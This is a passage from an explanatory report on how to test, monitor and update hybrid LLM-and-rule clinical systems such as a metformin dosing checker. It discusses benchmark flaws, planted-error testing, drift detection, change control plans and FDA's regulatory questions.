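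Thirty questions are also too few for a precise comparison. The system got 29 right and the best surgeon got 28, and the 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from 83% to 99.9%. The paper also has some counting errors. It gives the doctors' total as 172 mistakes, although its figures for the three groups add up to 204, and its breakdown by disease lists the system's single mistake twice.

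The researchers prepared every case as clear, structured text, and they say the system cannot handle an ambiguous scan report. The test therefore barely covered the extraction errors that Li and colleagues describe.

### Tests to ask for before release

A buyer should first ask for separate results for each component. The extraction results should come from the hospital's own documents, including poor scans and dictated notes, and should separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. If the letter gives an eGFR of 27, reading it as 25 changes nothing, but reading it as 72 removes the protection. For the rule program, testers should try values of 29, 30 and 31, a missing value, a wrong unit, and two results that disagree.

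Next, the developer should run the whole system with and without the rules, on the same cases and with the same LLM. Ideally, the developer would also test a version with the guideline only in the prompt, to show whether the separate check adds anything. Li and colleagues' results show why the intermediate versions matter. On 240 legal questions that required several steps of reasoning, the best method without a logic program scored 87.9%. Adding the logic program raised this to 98.8%. With restrictions and a second reading also added, the score was 97.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who saw only the first and last figures might credit the extra safeguards with an improvement that came from the logic program.

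Testers should also plant errors and record which step catches each one. They could swap two digits in a letter, insert a result from another patient, use a value from three years ago, or put metformin into a draft under a brand name. They should plant errors in the rules too, for example by changing the metformin limit from 30 to 20. If the test suite still passes, it would also miss the same change made by accident.

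Some test cases should fall outside the rules altogether, such as a new drug, a pregnant patient when the rules cover only other adults, or a symptom described in slang. The system should indicate that no rule applied or refer the case. The developer should report how often the system presents an unchecked output as checked.

Clinicians who wrote neither the rules nor the answer key should make the final judgement. They should see the patient's full record and decide whether the output could cause harm, without knowing which version of the system produced it. They may disagree with the guideline, and those disagreements are some of the most useful results. In the invented example, about 0.5% of released plans were dangerous, so the clinicians would have to review about 600 plans for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Developers can reduce this work by including more cases where the patient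 has several diseases or no rule applies, as long as they do not report the error rate in this sample as the system's average.

### Watching the system in use

These tests measure the system as it is on the day it goes live. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), later changes may affect the underlying model, its prompts, how it retrieves information, its guardrails, the logic that connects the parts, or the user interface. Patients and documents also change, even when the software does not.

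A hybrid makes some of this easier to detect because staff can count how often each rule blocks an order. Suppose a hospital has 200 metformin orders a week and the rule normally blocks ten. Chance alone would produce three or fewer blocks in only about one week in 100, so staff should investigate if that happens. Perhaps a nearby clinic has redesigned its letters, and the LLM now extracts the wrong number from them. But if the hospital monitors 50 such rules, chance alone will produce a warning about every two weeks, and staff may start ignoring the warnings.

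Other useful figures are the share of documents in which the LLM finds no value, the number of cases it refers to people, and the override rate for each rule. It is not obvious how high or low these figures must be before a hospital should act. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that FDA asked for advice on this in September 2025, including what should trigger a reassessment.

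Developers should also repeat their original benchmark. Innolitics has proposed doing so every night to detect when a supplier changes its model without notice. On a fixed set of 300 letters, a rise in the misreading rate from 1% to 3% would increase the expected number of errors from three to nine, which someone would probably notice. A rise to 1.5% would be easy to miss. A fixed set also cannot show that the hospital's letters have changed, so staff need to add recent ones.

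In its discussion paper on generative AI, FDA suggests that independent clinicians also review samples of real outputs, and asks whether supervisory software could do part of the monitoring. Software could review more cases than clinicians could, but if it uses the same LLM as the product, it may misread the same smudged letter in the same way.

Incident reports cover harm that does not show up in any count. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to regulators, normally within 30 days in the United States and 15 days in the EU (10 if a patient has died). Hospitals should also collect near misses, because a pharmacist who catches a wrong eGFR has found a fault that could have injured a patient. The system should store the original document, the extracted facts, every draft, and the versions of the rules and the LLM for each case, so that investigators can establish whether the extraction,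 the rules or the clinician failed. Reports cannot provide an error rate because they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

### Updating the rules and the model

Gorenshtein and colleagues expect that maintaining the medical knowledge will be the main obstacle to long-term use. They call for versioned knowledge with a recorded source and routine updates. In practice, each rule should name the guideline and edition it came from, and a specific clinician should be responsible for reviewing it. After a change, the developer should rerun the old test cases and inspect every case where the decision changed.

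When a rule changes, an LLM that learned from text reflecting the old guideline will produce more drafts that break the new rule. The veto will stop these drafts, but doctors will wait longer and the system will refer more cases to people. The hospital should check in advance that enough staff are available.

Developers need to test the whole system with each new version of the LLM, even if the supplier reports better scores. The new version might extract numbers more accurately but write "eGFR 27 (previously 72)" in a field where the program expects one number. The program could then reject the order, take the first number or take the last. Developers should use a fixed version where the supplier allows it, and their contract should require the supplier to notify them of changes to the model.

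National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that device makers may have to monitor their LLM supplier's model as well as their own product. FDA has suggested a voluntary file in which LLM suppliers would confidentially describe their models' design, training data and known failures in healthcare, and set out their commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their submissions. But FDA recognises that suppliers have little incentive to disclose this information.

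A predetermined change control plan like UpDoc's can cover some of these updates in advance. FDA's guidance asks for a description of the changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. For the metformin checker, the plan might look like this:

| Change | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Update the eGFR limit after a change in the drug's labelling | Two pharmacists approve the rule, and all boundary tests pass |
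| Read letters in a new format | No more than 1 in 100 low values read as 30 or above, with the test size fixed in advance |
| Replace the LLM with a named newer version | The whole system passes the original tests and a silent trial |
| Recommend a replacement drug | Not in the plan, because it changes the intended use |

Such plans suit hybrids because a developer can describe a change to a rule precisely and test it almost completely. They are less useful for unexpected changes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that US quality rules require new verification after a design change, but the performance of generative AI may drift even when the manufacturer has changed nothing.

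### Whether monitoring can replace evidence before release

In its discussion paper, FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely after release. Innolitics supports this and argues that safety checks would then continue long after FDA's review.

The invented example gives some support to both sides. A pre-launch study of 300 released plans would have about a 23% chance of finding none of the dangerous ones, so a system that goes on to release 48 of them could easily pass. Monitoring could draw on many hospitals and far more cases. But if clinicians reviewed a random 1% of the released plans, they would have only about a 38% chance of seeing any of the 48, and all 48 would already have reached the ward.

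The trade also depends on whether FDA can enforce it. Lenz writes that the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority, and Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) says the approach as a whole will almost certainly require changes to the statute. If a manufacturer launches with less evidence and then monitors poorly, patients bear the extra uncertainty without the monitoring meant to offset it. Earlier FDA guidance offered a similar trade by allowing data collected after launch to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use it.

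There is little reason to wait until a system is in use to measure errors that a developer can measure without exposing anyone to them. Extraction errors are the clearest example, since a few hundred old letters are enough to estimate them, and testers can check the rules with even less effort. The case for relying on monitoring is stronger for questions that arise only in use, such as how often staff override warnings after six months or which dangers nobody thought to write a rule for. Even then, a hospital could begin by having a pharmacist review every order and relax this as evidence accumulates.

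FDA has received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful products. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the head of FDA's digital health centre has said the agency aims to issue formal guidance. Until then, manufacturers have to meet the existing requirements for pre-release evidence, however good their monitoring plans are.
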